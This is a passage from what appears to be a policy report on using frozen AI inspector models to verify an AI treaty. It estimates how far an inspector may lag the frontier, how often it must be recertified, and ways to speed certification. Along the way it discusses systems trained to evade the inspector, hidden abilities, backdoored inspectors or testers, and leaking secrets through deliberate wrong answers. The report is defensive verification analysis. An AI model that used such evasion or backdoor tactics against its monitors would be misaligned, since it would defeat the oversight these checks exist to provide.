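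Using people also puts the developer's secrets at risk again. The parties could limit that risk by sending only doubtful cases to a human panel. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that it is best to accept a cheap checker's verdict when it is confident either way and pass uncertain cases to a stronger checker. The proof assumes that the cheap checker's confidence matches how often it is right, which may not be true of an outdated inspector. If the inspector confidently passes nearly everything, as the weak proof-checkers did, the panel will rarely see the violations it misses.

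### Turning a curve into a tolerated gap

None of these results gives negotiators a number they can put in a treaty. The results use different measures (Chatbot Arena points, faulty proof steps and hidden behaviours), and there is no established way to convert any of them into points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the research group Epoch AI's single score for general ability, which combines many benchmarks. The parties would have to measure, on their own tasks, how detection changes as an inspector falls further behind the frontier.

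Testers can estimate how well an inspector will perform against future systems by running older models against today's systems. They would take several models at known distances behind the frontier, give each the inspector's tools, and count the planted violations it misses. They should hold the false-alarm rate constant, because otherwise a model could miss fewer violations simply by flagging more systems.

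All numbers in the following example are invented except the statistical calculation in the last column. Two states agree that the inspector may miss at most 5% of hidden dangerous abilities. Five models of different strengths examine the same 300 sample systems, all of which contain a violation.

| Gap in ECI points | Violations missed | Measured miss rate | Highest plausible miss rate (95% confidence) |
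|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 4 | 1.3% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 8 | 2.7% | 4.8% |
| 6 | 15 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 8 | 30 | 10.0% | 13.3% |

Going by the measured miss rate, the inspector could fall 6 points behind the frontier. But with only 300 samples, the true miss rate at 6 points could be as high as 7.6%. At 4 points, the parties can be reasonably confident that the true rate is below 5%, so sampling error alone justifies a margin of 2 points.

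The parties need a further margin because a state that cheats will try harder than a test subject. In Engels and colleagues' games, the Houdinis were ordinary models following written instructions, and in Taylor and colleagues' experiment, the opposing team had three or four people. A government could spend months training a system to get past the frozen inspector. The parties could estimate the effect by paying a separate team to attack the inspector and measuring how much its miss rate rises, though this would give only a lower limit. Suppose they add 1 more point of margin, which makes the tolerated gap 3 points.

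This applies to one task. If the inspector has several, the task with the smallest tolerated gap sets the limit, unless the parties give that task to people or a separate tool. A very old inspector could be good enough for a treaty that required only log comparisons, but if the treaty also required checks for hidden abilities, the inspector might have to match the frontier.

The curve may also change over time. In the formula above, when extra ability helps the inspected side more than the inspector (*v* greater than *u*), the same gap causes the inspector to miss more violations in each new generation. The parties would therefore have to measure the curve again for every successor.

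If the inspector in the example is already 1 point behind when the parties freeze it, the frontier can advance by only 2 more points before they have to replace the inspector. Those 2 points have to cover the frontier's progress during both the certification lag and the service life.

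## How often recertification would be needed

If the frontier keeps growing at its recent pace and the parties tolerate a gap of 10 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index between the inspector model and the frontier, the inspector could be at most eight months old on its last day of use. Certification time counts toward those eight months, so if certification takes six months, the parties need a newly certified inspector every two months, and if it takes a year, the inspector is out of date before its first inspection.

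The 10-point tolerated gap is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for a real inspector. Frontier growth is better documented, though published rates differ by more than a factor of two.

### How fast the frontier is growing

The best-known measure of growth is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes at a stated success rate. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) helped introduce it at METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR timed human experts on software and research tasks, then worked out the task length at which each AI model succeeded half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, this was about 50 minutes. The horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster from 2024.

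In January, METR (2026) repeated the exercise with 228 tasks instead of 170. The doubling time was still about 196 days when measured from 2019, but it was 131 days from 2023 and only 89 days from 2024.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks hacking tasks at a stricter success rate of 80%. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a doubling time of 4.7 months as of February 2026, down from 8 months in a November 2025 estimate. The next two leading models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded both trends. AISI also fitted a trend to METR's software results at the 80% success rate and got a doubling time of 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included.

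*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results on 20 November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information.

The last column of this table is calculated from the doubling times.

| Measure | Doubling time | Growth of the horizon in a year |
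|---|---|---|
| METR, software, since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| METR, software, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| METR, software, since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |
| AISI, hacking, November 2025 estimate | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
| AISI, hacking, February 2026 estimate | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| AISI's fit of METR's 80% results, since late 2024 | 4 to 4.2 months | 7- to 8-fold |
| METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

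The ECI rises by a number of points each year rather than doubling. Epoch AI estimated the pace at about 15 points a year in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, using data up to December 2025, and at 14 in a September 2026 update.

Naam reports a rule of thumb in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, fifteen points a year is three doublings, or one every four months, which matches AISI's reading of METR's data.

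### Why the rates disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of starting date. METR's 196-day and 89-day figures come from overlapping data, and they differ because progress sped up. The recent pace is more relevant to a treaty, but a shorter period contains fewer models, so the estimate is less reliable. METR publishes a range of 107 to 161 days for its estimate since 2023 and no range for its estimate since 2024.

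The measured doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For the period since 2023, METR's old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and its new tasks gave 131 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

Errors in timing the human experts seem to matter less. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for failed human attempts and uncertain timings. It found that the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. These errors should therefore have little effect on a recertification schedule, which depends much more on how fast the frontier moves than on exactly where it stands. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger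 experts, a possible bias that remains untested.

Growth inside one company can also differ from growth at the frontier. METR examined Anthropic's internal data and reported on 5 November that scores on the company's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user reads the new trend on METR's graph as 29 points a year.

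That rate may not apply to every developer, for several reasons. Naam notes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself warned that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the data from public models alone could reflect a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace, though he thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out. Still, 29 points a year is a reasonable fast case, and the parties might have to plan for it.

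Another objection is that all these measures rely on tasks a computer can mark. Naam argues that real work is much harder for AI. From data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI, he estimates that models are 80% reliable on 16-minute tasks at OpenAI and nine-minute tasks at Google. These estimates are less than a thirtieth of what he gets by converting ECI scores into time horizons. He also finds that OpenAI's figure grew far more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend.

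METR's latest results partly support him. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models still lag at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. An inspector that had to invent its own tests would need this skill. Models have improved quickly at hacking, which is easy to mark and is one of the dangers an inspector might look for. So the systems under inspection could gain dangerous skills faster than new inspectors get better at finding them.

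### Why readings above 16 hours are unreliable

METR finds a model's horizon by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. Success is nearly certain on short tasks and falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR can locate this point only if the test includes enough tasks that the model fails.

By early 2026, METR was running out of tasks hard enough to test the best models. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper limit on the model's ability. The January set had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for just five of those and relied on estimates for the rest.

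Horizon estimates are very uncertain. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR estimated Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is about 12 times the bottom, which is equivalent to more than 14 months of progress at a four-month doubling time.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. AISI reached a similar limit. Its longest hacking task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, even though AISI capped how much text the model could process. Without the cap, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

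METR's November update includes much longer tasks, which should raise the limit on what its tests can measure for a while. Without tests like these, treaty parties couldn't tell when their inspector model had become too old.

### Calculating the longest service life

Let *s* be the capability gap on the day the parties freeze the model (called *G* earlier), and let *g* now be the frontier's growth per year. Let *L* be the certification lag and *R* the service life, both in years. On the inspector's last day of use its weights are *L* + *R* years old, so the gap is

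*s* + *g*(*L* + *R*)

The gap must not exceed the tolerated gap, *T*. Rearranging gives the longest possible service life:

*R* ≤ (*T* − *s*) ÷ *g* − *L*

The term (*T* − *s*) ÷ *g* is the greatest age the weights can reach before the gap becomes too large. Certification takes some of that time, and the inspector is usable for the rest. If certification takes all of it, no renewal schedule will help, because each successor will also be too old by the time it enters service.

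Suppose the frontier grows by 15 points a year, the inspector is level with it when frozen, and the tolerated gap is 10 points. The inspector then stays usable for 10 ÷ 15 of a year, or eight months, after it is frozen.

| Certification lag | Gap on the first day of use | Longest service life | Certifications needed per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.25 points | 7 months | 1.7 |
| 3 months | 3.75 points | 5 months | 2.4 |
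| 6 months | 7.5 points | 2 months | 6 |
| 7 months | 8.75 points | 1 month | 12 |
| 12 months | 15 points | None | No number is enough |

The workload rises steeply as the lag approaches eight months. Lengthening the lag from six months to seven doubles the number of certifications, while shortening it from six months to three reduces the number by more than half.

The assumption that the inspector starts level with the frontier is generous. At this growth rate, every point of starting gap shortens the service life by 0.8 months. The frontier also includes systems that nobody outside the developer can use. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR saw scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public one. If the best secret system is three months ahead of anything the parties can freeze, the inspector starts 3.75 points behind, and its maximum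 age falls from eight months to five. A six-month certification would leave no time for inspections.

The tolerated gap could also be much smaller than 10 points. In the earlier invented example, it was 3 points and the starting gap was 1. At 15 points a year, that inspector could be no more than seven weeks old.

### The same calculation with time horizons

With a four-month doubling time, the length of task that frontier systems can handle doubles three times during a 12-month certification lag. The systems awaiting inspection can therefore handle tasks 8 times as long as frontier systems could when the parties froze the inspector. Over a 36-month lag, task length would double nine times, a 512-fold increase, if the trend held that long.

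Suppose the best systems could manage an eight-hour task on the day of the freeze. A year later they would manage 64-hour tasks, and after three years 4,096-hour tasks, about two years of full-time work for one person. The three-year figure is far beyond anything METR has measured, so it is better treated as a warning about long lags than as a forecast.

A horizon eight times as long also doesn't mean that the inspector misses eight times as many violations. By Naam's rule of thumb, a tolerated gap of 10 ECI points equals two doublings of the horizon, so the inspector could cope with systems whose horizon is up to four times the frontier's at the freeze. If the horizon doubles every four months, the inspector again reaches its limit after eight months.

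Other doubling times change the limit considerably. At METR's 89 days, the inspector would reach the limit when it was just under six months old, at 131 days between eight and nine months, and at 196 days almost 13 months. The parties could therefore use the same organisation's data and disagree by seven months about when an inspector expires, simply because they started the trend in different years.

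### A check against the past year

Suppose two states had frozen an inspector at the level of GPT-5 when it came out in August 2025. GPT-5 scored 150 on the ECI. Thirteen months later, in September 2026, the inspector would have faced GPT-6 Astra, which scored 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

The formula gives a gap of about 16 points for 13 months at 15 points a year, and the actual gap was 17. With a tolerated gap of 10 points, the inspector would have been usable until roughly April 2026. If certification had taken a year, the inspector would have started work in August 2026, four months after that date.

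This test isn't completely independent, because GPT-5 was part of the data behind Epoch AI's growth rate. But the 15-point estimate used no data from after December 2025, and the frontier stayed close to that pace for the next nine months.

Time horizons give a similar result. METR's January figures put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, and Faisal reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks of about a working week, or roughly 2,400 minutes. This is an elevenfold increase, or one doubling every 3.7 months. The comparison is rough, since METR changed its tasks in between and "about a week" is imprecise.

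### Overlapping certifications

With a six-month lag and a two-month service life, the parties have to freeze a new model every two months, while its predecessors are still in certification. If they waited for one inspector to retire before starting on the next, they would have two months of inspections followed by six months without any.

| Inspector | Frozen | First use | Last use | Age at first use | Age at last use |
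|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Month 0 | Month 6 | Month 8 | 6 months | 8 months |
| B | Month 2 | Month 8 | Month 10 | 6 months | 8 months |
| C | Month 4 | Month 10 | Month 12 | 6 months | 8 months |
| D | Month 6 | Month 12 | Month 14 | 6 months | 8 months |

In month 5, inspectors A, B and C are all in certification. From then on, three are always in certification, because the parties freeze D when A enters service. In general, the number in certification at once is the lag divided by the service life, rounded up.

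Overlapping keeps an inspector in service at all times, but each one still starts work six months old and 7.5 points behind the frontier. With a 12-month lag, each would start 15 points behind, even if the parties froze a new model every week.

Certifying six times a year would also take a lot of resources. The parties would need six sets of testers' reports and six decisions by both governments. If they had to show a miss rate below 1% each time, with sample systems they couldn't reuse, they would need at least 1,794 samples a year. They would also need a new model near the frontier every two months.

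The schedule also leaves little room for a failed certification. If B failed, no replacement for A would be ready until C in month 10, when A would be 12.5 points behind. The parties would have to either keep using A past its limit or go two months without an inspector. Inspectors that share a design may well share a fault, so a problem in B could also disqualify C and D.

### Fixed dates or triggers

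The parties could renew the inspector on fixed dates, or whenever a new frontier model appears.

Fixed dates are easier to plan around. Both governments can book testers and prepare sample systems in advance, and neither can move a date without the other's agreement. But they would have to choose the interval from a forecast, and even specialists have forecast badly. In January 2026 Cotra guessed that the longest 50% horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By early March, after the estimate for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts had been much too conservative. By November, the best models had a horizon of about a working week on METR's new tasks.

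Progress can also come in jumps that a fixed schedule would miss. Lee notes that METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If that doubling was real, it equaled about 5 ECI points, half the tolerated gap in the example.

If every new release triggered recertification, the parties would start a new certification about once a month, sometimes for a model no stronger than the last. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after two and a half months. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* dates the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November, 11 weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. METR added models to its tracker on ten dates between August 2025 and May 2026, and it skipped several other models.

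Some large gains also happen without a release. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer version under the same name. The newer version completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before. Anthropic's training runs for three stronger models ended between July and October 2026, and METR's November report still listed all three as unreleased.

A trigger based on measured ability would cover these cases. The parties could, for example, agree to retire the inspector once any system, released or not, scores more than 10 points above it. They would then need quick and accurate measurements, which are hard to get. METR says a time-horizon evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and its review of Anthropic took 11 weeks, long enough for the frontier to gain about 3 points. Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed, because with an estimate as uncertain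 as the one for Opus 4.6, a trigger could go off about five months too early or ten months too late.

Another possible measure is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Zvi reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI published how its models' perplexity had improved over time in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and proposed using it to pace AI development. A developer can record perplexity before a model is finished, so it could give the parties early warning. But it leaves out the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Newsroom America credits this stage with recent gains in coding and mathematics. The other side would also need a way to check the developer's figures.

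A trigger cannot shorten certification. If the lag is six months and the parties start work on a successor only when a much stronger system appears, that system will have no adequate inspector for six months. A trigger can help the parties retire an inspector early or switch to a successor that is already close to approval. The best arrangement would probably combine a trigger with fixed dates. The parties would freeze successors on fixed dates, and each certificate would expire on its own fixed date or when a system passes the agreed limit, whichever comes first.

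### Results for the three schedules

The earlier step-by-step estimates gave certification lags of three months, one year and three years. This table shows the formula's results for each lag, assuming no starting gap.

| | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification lag | 3 months | 12 months | 36 months |
| Gap on the first day, at 15 points a year | 3.75 points | 15 points | 45 points |
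| Growth of the frontier's horizon during the lag, with a 4-month doubling time | 1.7-fold | 8-fold | 512-fold |
| Longest service life: tolerated gap 10, growth 15 a year | 5 months | None | None |
| Longest service life: tolerated gap 10, growth 29 a year | About 1 month | None | None |
| Longest service life: tolerated gap 20, growth 15 a year | 13 months | 4 months | None |
| Tolerated gap needed for a full year of service, at 15 points a year | 18.75 points | 30 points | 60 points |

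The certification lag has the largest effect on how long a model stays usable, because it varies by 33 months between the fast and slow schedules and each month saved adds a month of service. Uncertainty about growth matters less. With a tolerated gap of 10 points, a model can be at most about four months old if the frontier grows by 29 points a year, and between eight and nine months old if it grows by 14. Of all METR's doubling times, only the one since 2019 would leave any usable time under the middle schedule, and it would leave less than a month.

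The tolerated gap comes second and is the least certain input. Doubling it to 20 points would give the middle schedule four months of service. If it were only 2 points, as in the invented example, even the fast schedule would fail.

The middle schedule would work with a tolerated gap of 10 points only if the frontier grew by less than 10 points a year, about a third slower than now. That would probably require an agreement to slow development.

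## Ways to shorten certification and what each costs

If the parties tolerate a gap of 10 points and the frontier grows by 15 points a year, an inspector model can be at most eight months old. Certification takes 12 months in the middle schedule, so the parties would have to shorten it by more than four months to use the inspector at all.

Those 12 months consist of three months of accuracy testing, six months of authentication (with the three-month host security check running at the same time) and three months for approval. The savings below are estimates against this schedule, because nobody has tried any of these methods on an inspector model.

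### Approve the container once and change only the model

The container is the sealed computer, the software that loads the inspector, and the device that displays its answer. The parties would examine the container thoroughly once and then swap models in and out, much as Sandia hopes to reuse trusted modules in new radiation detectors.

The container has to prove which model is inside and what that model did. Duddu and He's version produces three kinds of record:

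- a fingerprint of the model's weights
- a fingerprint of each input, which pins down what went in without revealing it
- a record that ties together the model, its instructions, the inputs and the answer

The chip signs each record with a secret key built into the hardware. The signature also covers a random number the checking side has just chosen, so nobody can pass off an old record as a new one. In Duddu and He's tests, producing these records added less than 0.2% to the running time. State A could therefore show State B that a "pass" came from the certified inspector and not from a doctored copy. The container also pads every answer to a fixed length, so nobody can infer what the model wrote from how long it took.

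This method mainly shortens the host security check. In the middle schedule, that check runs alongside authentication, which takes twice as long, so removing the check entirely would leave the lag at 12 months. In the slow schedule, where the checks run one after another, shortening it could save up to six months. The larger benefit is that the parties could change models often without reopening the argument about hardware.

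The parties would have to repeat the accuracy tests after every model swap, because approving the container doesn't show how well the next model will work in it. Duddu and He ran models from three developers with the same defences. On one task, finding what several private lists had in common, the defences cut one model's score from 0.78 to 0.64 (out of 1) and barely changed the other two. But approval of the container only has to cover leaks. If the output is always a single "pass" or "fail", released at a fixed time, the limit on what can leak through it is the same for every model.

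Model size is a harder problem. Duddu and He chose small models so that everything would fit on one Nvidia chip. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that current methods can prove which version of a model is running, but that today's protected hardware is typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes of memory. A container approved this year could be too small for next year's inspector. The parties could build in spare memory, but they would have to guess how much.

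### Agree in advance which changes need no new approval

Medical regulators have a similar problem, because developers want to keep improving AI software after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer submit a "predetermined change control plan" with a new device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, their effects, and how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them. Once the FDA has accepted the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The guidance also explains which changes still need one, as Brown and Szewczyk note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025).

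*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one such update. In 2024 the FDA authorised Fibresolve, which reads chest scans for signs of a lung disease. Its maker then used its change plan to add a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. The plan had already set the test for the new version, which could be at most 10 percentage points worse than the old one.

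The researchers tested both versions on the same 300 patients. The new version detected 44.6% of cases, up from 41.0% for the old one, and correctly cleared 88.0% of the other patients, up from 86.6%. These gains are small enough to be due to chance. Some of the researchers also work for the maker. The old version stayed in use as a fallback for patients whose lung capacity was unknown.

Evidence from other devices is limited. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found documented plans for only a minority of the devices authorised in 2024, although the FDA didn't finalise its rules until that December. The Fibresolve case doesn't show that plans make updates fast, since the comparison came out about two years after the original authorisation.

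For an inspector model, a plan would mostly shorten approval. If governments allowed one month for objections, as chemical weapons inspectors do for a new product of an approved type, the lag would fall from 12 months to ten. If testers could also authenticate only what had changed, and if that halved their work (a guess), the lag would fall to seven months.

An inspector's plan would have to be stricter than Fibresolve's. The same 300 patients remain a fair test for Fibresolve because lung disease doesn't adapt to avoid detection. An inspector's test samples go out of date as methods of concealment improve, so "no worse than before" on old samples would be too low a standard. Repeated updates could also gradually reduce accuracy. If each update were compared only with the one before it, five updates could each lose two points and still pass, for a total loss of ten points. Fibresolve's plan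 guards against this by comparing each new version with the originally authorised one.

The more serious difficulty is that a change small enough to describe in advance may be too small to keep up with the frontier. Catching up will often require a new base model, and a plan broad enough to allow any new base model would leave plenty of room for a backdoor. The EU's AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a developer defined at the first assessment, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the law doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. Rival governments would probably argue about how much detail to require. The same article mentions that American, Canadian and British regulators published joint principles for such plans in 2023, but those countries are allies.

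Still, some useful improvements don't change the weights. Better tools alone made Sheshadri and colleagues' auditor much more successful. A plan could cover new tools and instructions, while new weights would still go through full certification. This would do more to extend an inspector's service life than to shorten the lag.

### Grant provisional approval while testing continues

Companies that sell encryption products to the US government usually need a certificate under the FIPS 140 standard. A private laboratory tests the product, known as a cryptographic module, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reviews the laboratory's report. NIST's *Modules In Process List* says that reports wait until reviewers are available.

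The wait can be much longer than the review. The website sec-certs tracks individual modules, including two that finished in mid-2026, one from Intel (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for its network module) and one from Amazon (sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* for its security engine).

| Module | Waiting for a reviewer | Under review | Resolving comments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | 250 days | 50 days | 41 days | 341 days |
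| Amazon | 329 days | 25 days | 23 days | 377 days |

Waiting took up 73% of the time for Intel's module and 87% for Amazon's. ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs* gives a longer wait of nearly two years before review begins, so these two modules may have had shorter waits than usual.

In June 2024, NIST's validation programme began issuing interim certificates to shorten the queue. *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation*, by the testing laboratory atsec, says these lasted two years instead of the usual five and gave less assurance because the review was less rigorous. According to Corsec's *Resolution on the CMVP's FIPS 140 Queue*, companies could make only a few kinds of change to a module with an interim certificate.

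Testing laboratories disagree about how well the interim certificates worked. Late in 2024, atsec described the queue as much improved. Lawlor (2025), from another laboratory, said in a conference presentation a year later that the certificates had not cut waiting times significantly. Lawlor counted 236 modules in process and estimated that the whole programme had about 15 people to handle them. Issuing weaker certificates had not added reviewers. The programme was aiming for a six-month queue by the end of 2025, but the Amazon module was still waiting in April 2026.

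The parties would spend most of an inspector model's certification lag testing rather than waiting. They could run the accuracy tests and the host security check together for three months, take a month to grant provisional approval, and continue authentication while the inspector is in use. The first inspection would then happen in month 4 instead of month 12. The host security check has to finish before that inspection because a host can't take back leaked weights.

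This saves a lot of time, but with a tolerated gap of 10 points, the inspector is out of date in month 8, four months before its full certificate is due. Every inspector would therefore be used only under a provisional certificate, even if the parties ran overlapping certifications. Interim certificates could be a temporary measure for encryption modules, which stay useful for years, but provisional approval would become the normal arrangement for inspectors. The search for backdoors would always finish too late to stop a bad model from being used.

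Finishing certification late is still better than never finishing it, because if testers found a backdoor in month 10, the parties could use a newer inspector to re-examine every system that the faulty one had passed. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes this kind of delayed check in its design. The host keeps its own records and hands over only their fingerprints. The other side can later demand that any record be checked with newer software, so a cheater has to guess what future software will be able to catch.

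None of this would undo the harm from a dangerous system already released. The parties could limit that harm by allowing only a small release after a provisional "pass" and a full release once a second inspector agrees.

### Let each side bring its own inspector

The slowest step in the middle schedule is authentication, when each side searches a shared model for backdoors. If each side brought a model it had built itself, neither would have to search the other's.

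Cankaya proposes a similar solution for chips. Because arms-control researchers have managed to build only very simple electronics that both sides trust, the working paper recommends giving up on shared chips and comparing the results of separate ones:

1. The host, the inspecting side and a third party each install a small computer cluster in a sealed, guarded room at the host's data centre.
2. Optical splitters send identical data to all three clusters.
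3. Each cluster does the same work independently.
4. The clusters compare answers before anything leaves the room.
5. If the answers match, both sides receive the result. If they don't, nothing leaves, and an investigation begins.

The two sides need to trust only simple parts that contain no logic, such as the splitters, where strands of glass touch. Cankaya notes that aircraft, railways and spacecraft already run redundant computers and compare their outputs, though usually to catch accidental faults. The complete system is still only a design, and Cankaya invites readers to find flaws in it.

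In an inspector regime, each cluster would run its owner's inspector. When A's new system is due for inspection, B's inspector examines a copy on B's cluster, which is inside A's building. A's inspector does the same on A's cluster. B has no reason to trust A's verdict on A's own system, so A's inspector mostly serves to protect A from false accusations.

**Keeping A's secrets from B's model.** B's inspector reads A's weights, so A must control everything that leaves B's cluster. In Cankaya's design, a splitter gives A a copy of every outgoing message. The message then passes through A's gateway, which converts it from light to an electrical signal and back, and can change its timing. This removes anything hidden in the light or the timing. B gets a copy of the gateway's output to confirm that A hasn't altered the verdict.

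Afterwards, the parties have to make sure that B's cluster keeps nothing. Cankaya describes a way to wipe a machine by filling its memory with random data and then asking for random pieces of it. If the machine returns them correctly and fast enough, it has no room left for anything else. This takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks.

B wants to keep its inspector's weights and test questions secret. Because B's cluster runs its own copy of A's system, the questions never pass through A's computers or reach A's inspector. The weak point is that B's cluster is in A's building, so B has to rely on guards, cameras and sensors to stop A's engineers from opening it.

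Disagreement between two AI inspectors would be much less informative than disagreement between the computers in Cankaya's original setting. Three honest computers that repeat the same calculation under the right conditions should get exactly the same result, so a mismatch means a fault, a false claim or an attack. Two inspectors can reach different conclusions even when both are honest. If each wrongly fails 2% of honest systems, and their mistakes are independent, they will disagree on 3.9% of those systems.

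The working paper leaves the governments to write the rules for an investigation. One reasonable rule is that a "fail" counts only if the inspector supplies a test that others can repeat, such as a question that makes the system give instructions for a pathogen. All three clusters would run the test inside the sealed room. If the dangerous behaviour appears on all of them, A's inspector can't overrule the result by insisting on "pass", and if it doesn't appear, B can't block the system on suspicion alone. This would largely prevent either side from blocking or clearing whatever it liked.

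The rule works less well when an inspector suspects that a system is hiding an ability but can't get the system to show it. Those cases would have to go to the third party's inspector or a human panel, and A's system would stay unreleased in the meantime.

Disagreements can also leak secrets. Cankaya warns that a dishonest device can leak one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong answer, and recommends agreeing on a maximum fault rate. Suppose the parties allow each inspector three unconfirmed "fails" a year. An honest inspector that checks 50 honest systems a year, with a 2% chance of wrongly failing each, would exceed this limit in fewer than one year in 50. If a state's inspector keeps exceeding it, honest errors are probably not the reason.

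Without authentication, the first pair of inspectors would be ready in about nine months. The clusters and comparison rules would then already be approved, so each side could replace its own inspector after about three months of its own accuracy testing. That would save nine months on every later model.

The main objection is that A's rival would install a computer next to A's most valuable secrets, and A couldn't examine it. Cankaya concedes that practically no leakage to the inspecting side is tolerable and that even a few bits could matter, but replies that the room could be as small as three server racks, which is much easier to guard than a whole data centre. It is doubtful that an intelligence agency would accept this. The method is also less attractive to a country with a weaker AI industry, because its inspector would start further behind the frontier.

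### Let AI systems do much of the testing

AI agents could shorten both accuracy testing and authentication by building sample systems, running thousands of trials, searching the inspector for backdoors and drafting the reports. If they cut those steps to one and two months, as in the fast schedule, and approval still took three months, the lag would be six months.

There is some precedent for automating certification, though it involves conventional products. NIST has been working with laboratories and companies to automate its encryption programme, and atsec's *Updates on the ACMVP at ICMC 2026* reports that a demonstration server was running by May 2025.

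*Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1 to extract facts from 1,227 FDA summaries of AI medical devices. On the 130 summaries that researchers had earlier read by hand, the model's answers matched theirs between 82% and 97% of the time, depending on the question. This is useful for getting through a backlog, but reading a report is much easier than finding a deliberately hidden backdoor.

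The same study shows why the choice of testing model matters. GPT-4.1 also classified reports of device problems by how serious the event was, and its classification differed from the manufacturer's in 119 cases. Li and colleagues then had two models judge which classification was better. GPT-4.1 chose its own earlier answer in 102 cases, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose GPT-4.1's answer in only 80. GPT-4.1's assessment may have been the more accurate one, since human reviewers of a smaller sample preferred its classification 88% of the time. On a different kind of classification, the two models differed by only three percentage points. Two rival states would notice every such difference and suspect the testing model of favouritism.

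An obvious objection is that if the parties need a trusted AI to certify the inspector, they first have to certify the trusted AI. If they already had an AI they both trusted, they could use it as the inspector.

The complaint is only partly right, because both sides can check a flaw that an AI tester finds without trusting the tester. If it finds a phrase that makes the inspector pass a dangerous system, they can type in the phrase and see the result, no matter who built the tester. Each government could therefore test its own copy of the inspector with its newest and least-studied models, without freezing or certifying those models. An unreliable tester would waste some time by raising false alarms, which the parties would discard.

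A report that the tester found nothing, by contrast, depends on trust. The inspector may be sound, the tester may not be good enough, or somebody may have built the tester to overlook a particular backdoor. The parties can reduce this doubt by adapting Brotz's idea of planted changes, with each side secretly putting backdoors in practice copies of the inspector for the other side's testers to find. A clean report is much stronger evidence if the testers find 18 of 20 planted backdoors than if they find two.

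People would still have to read the evidence, as the human researcher did in Treutlein and colleagues' trial. They would also have to trust the AI testing system on the hardest question, which is whether a model has no backdoor when the tests find none.

### The five methods compared

All the times in this table are estimates against the middle schedule's 12 months.

| Method | Time saved | New risk | Readiness |
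|---|---|---|---|
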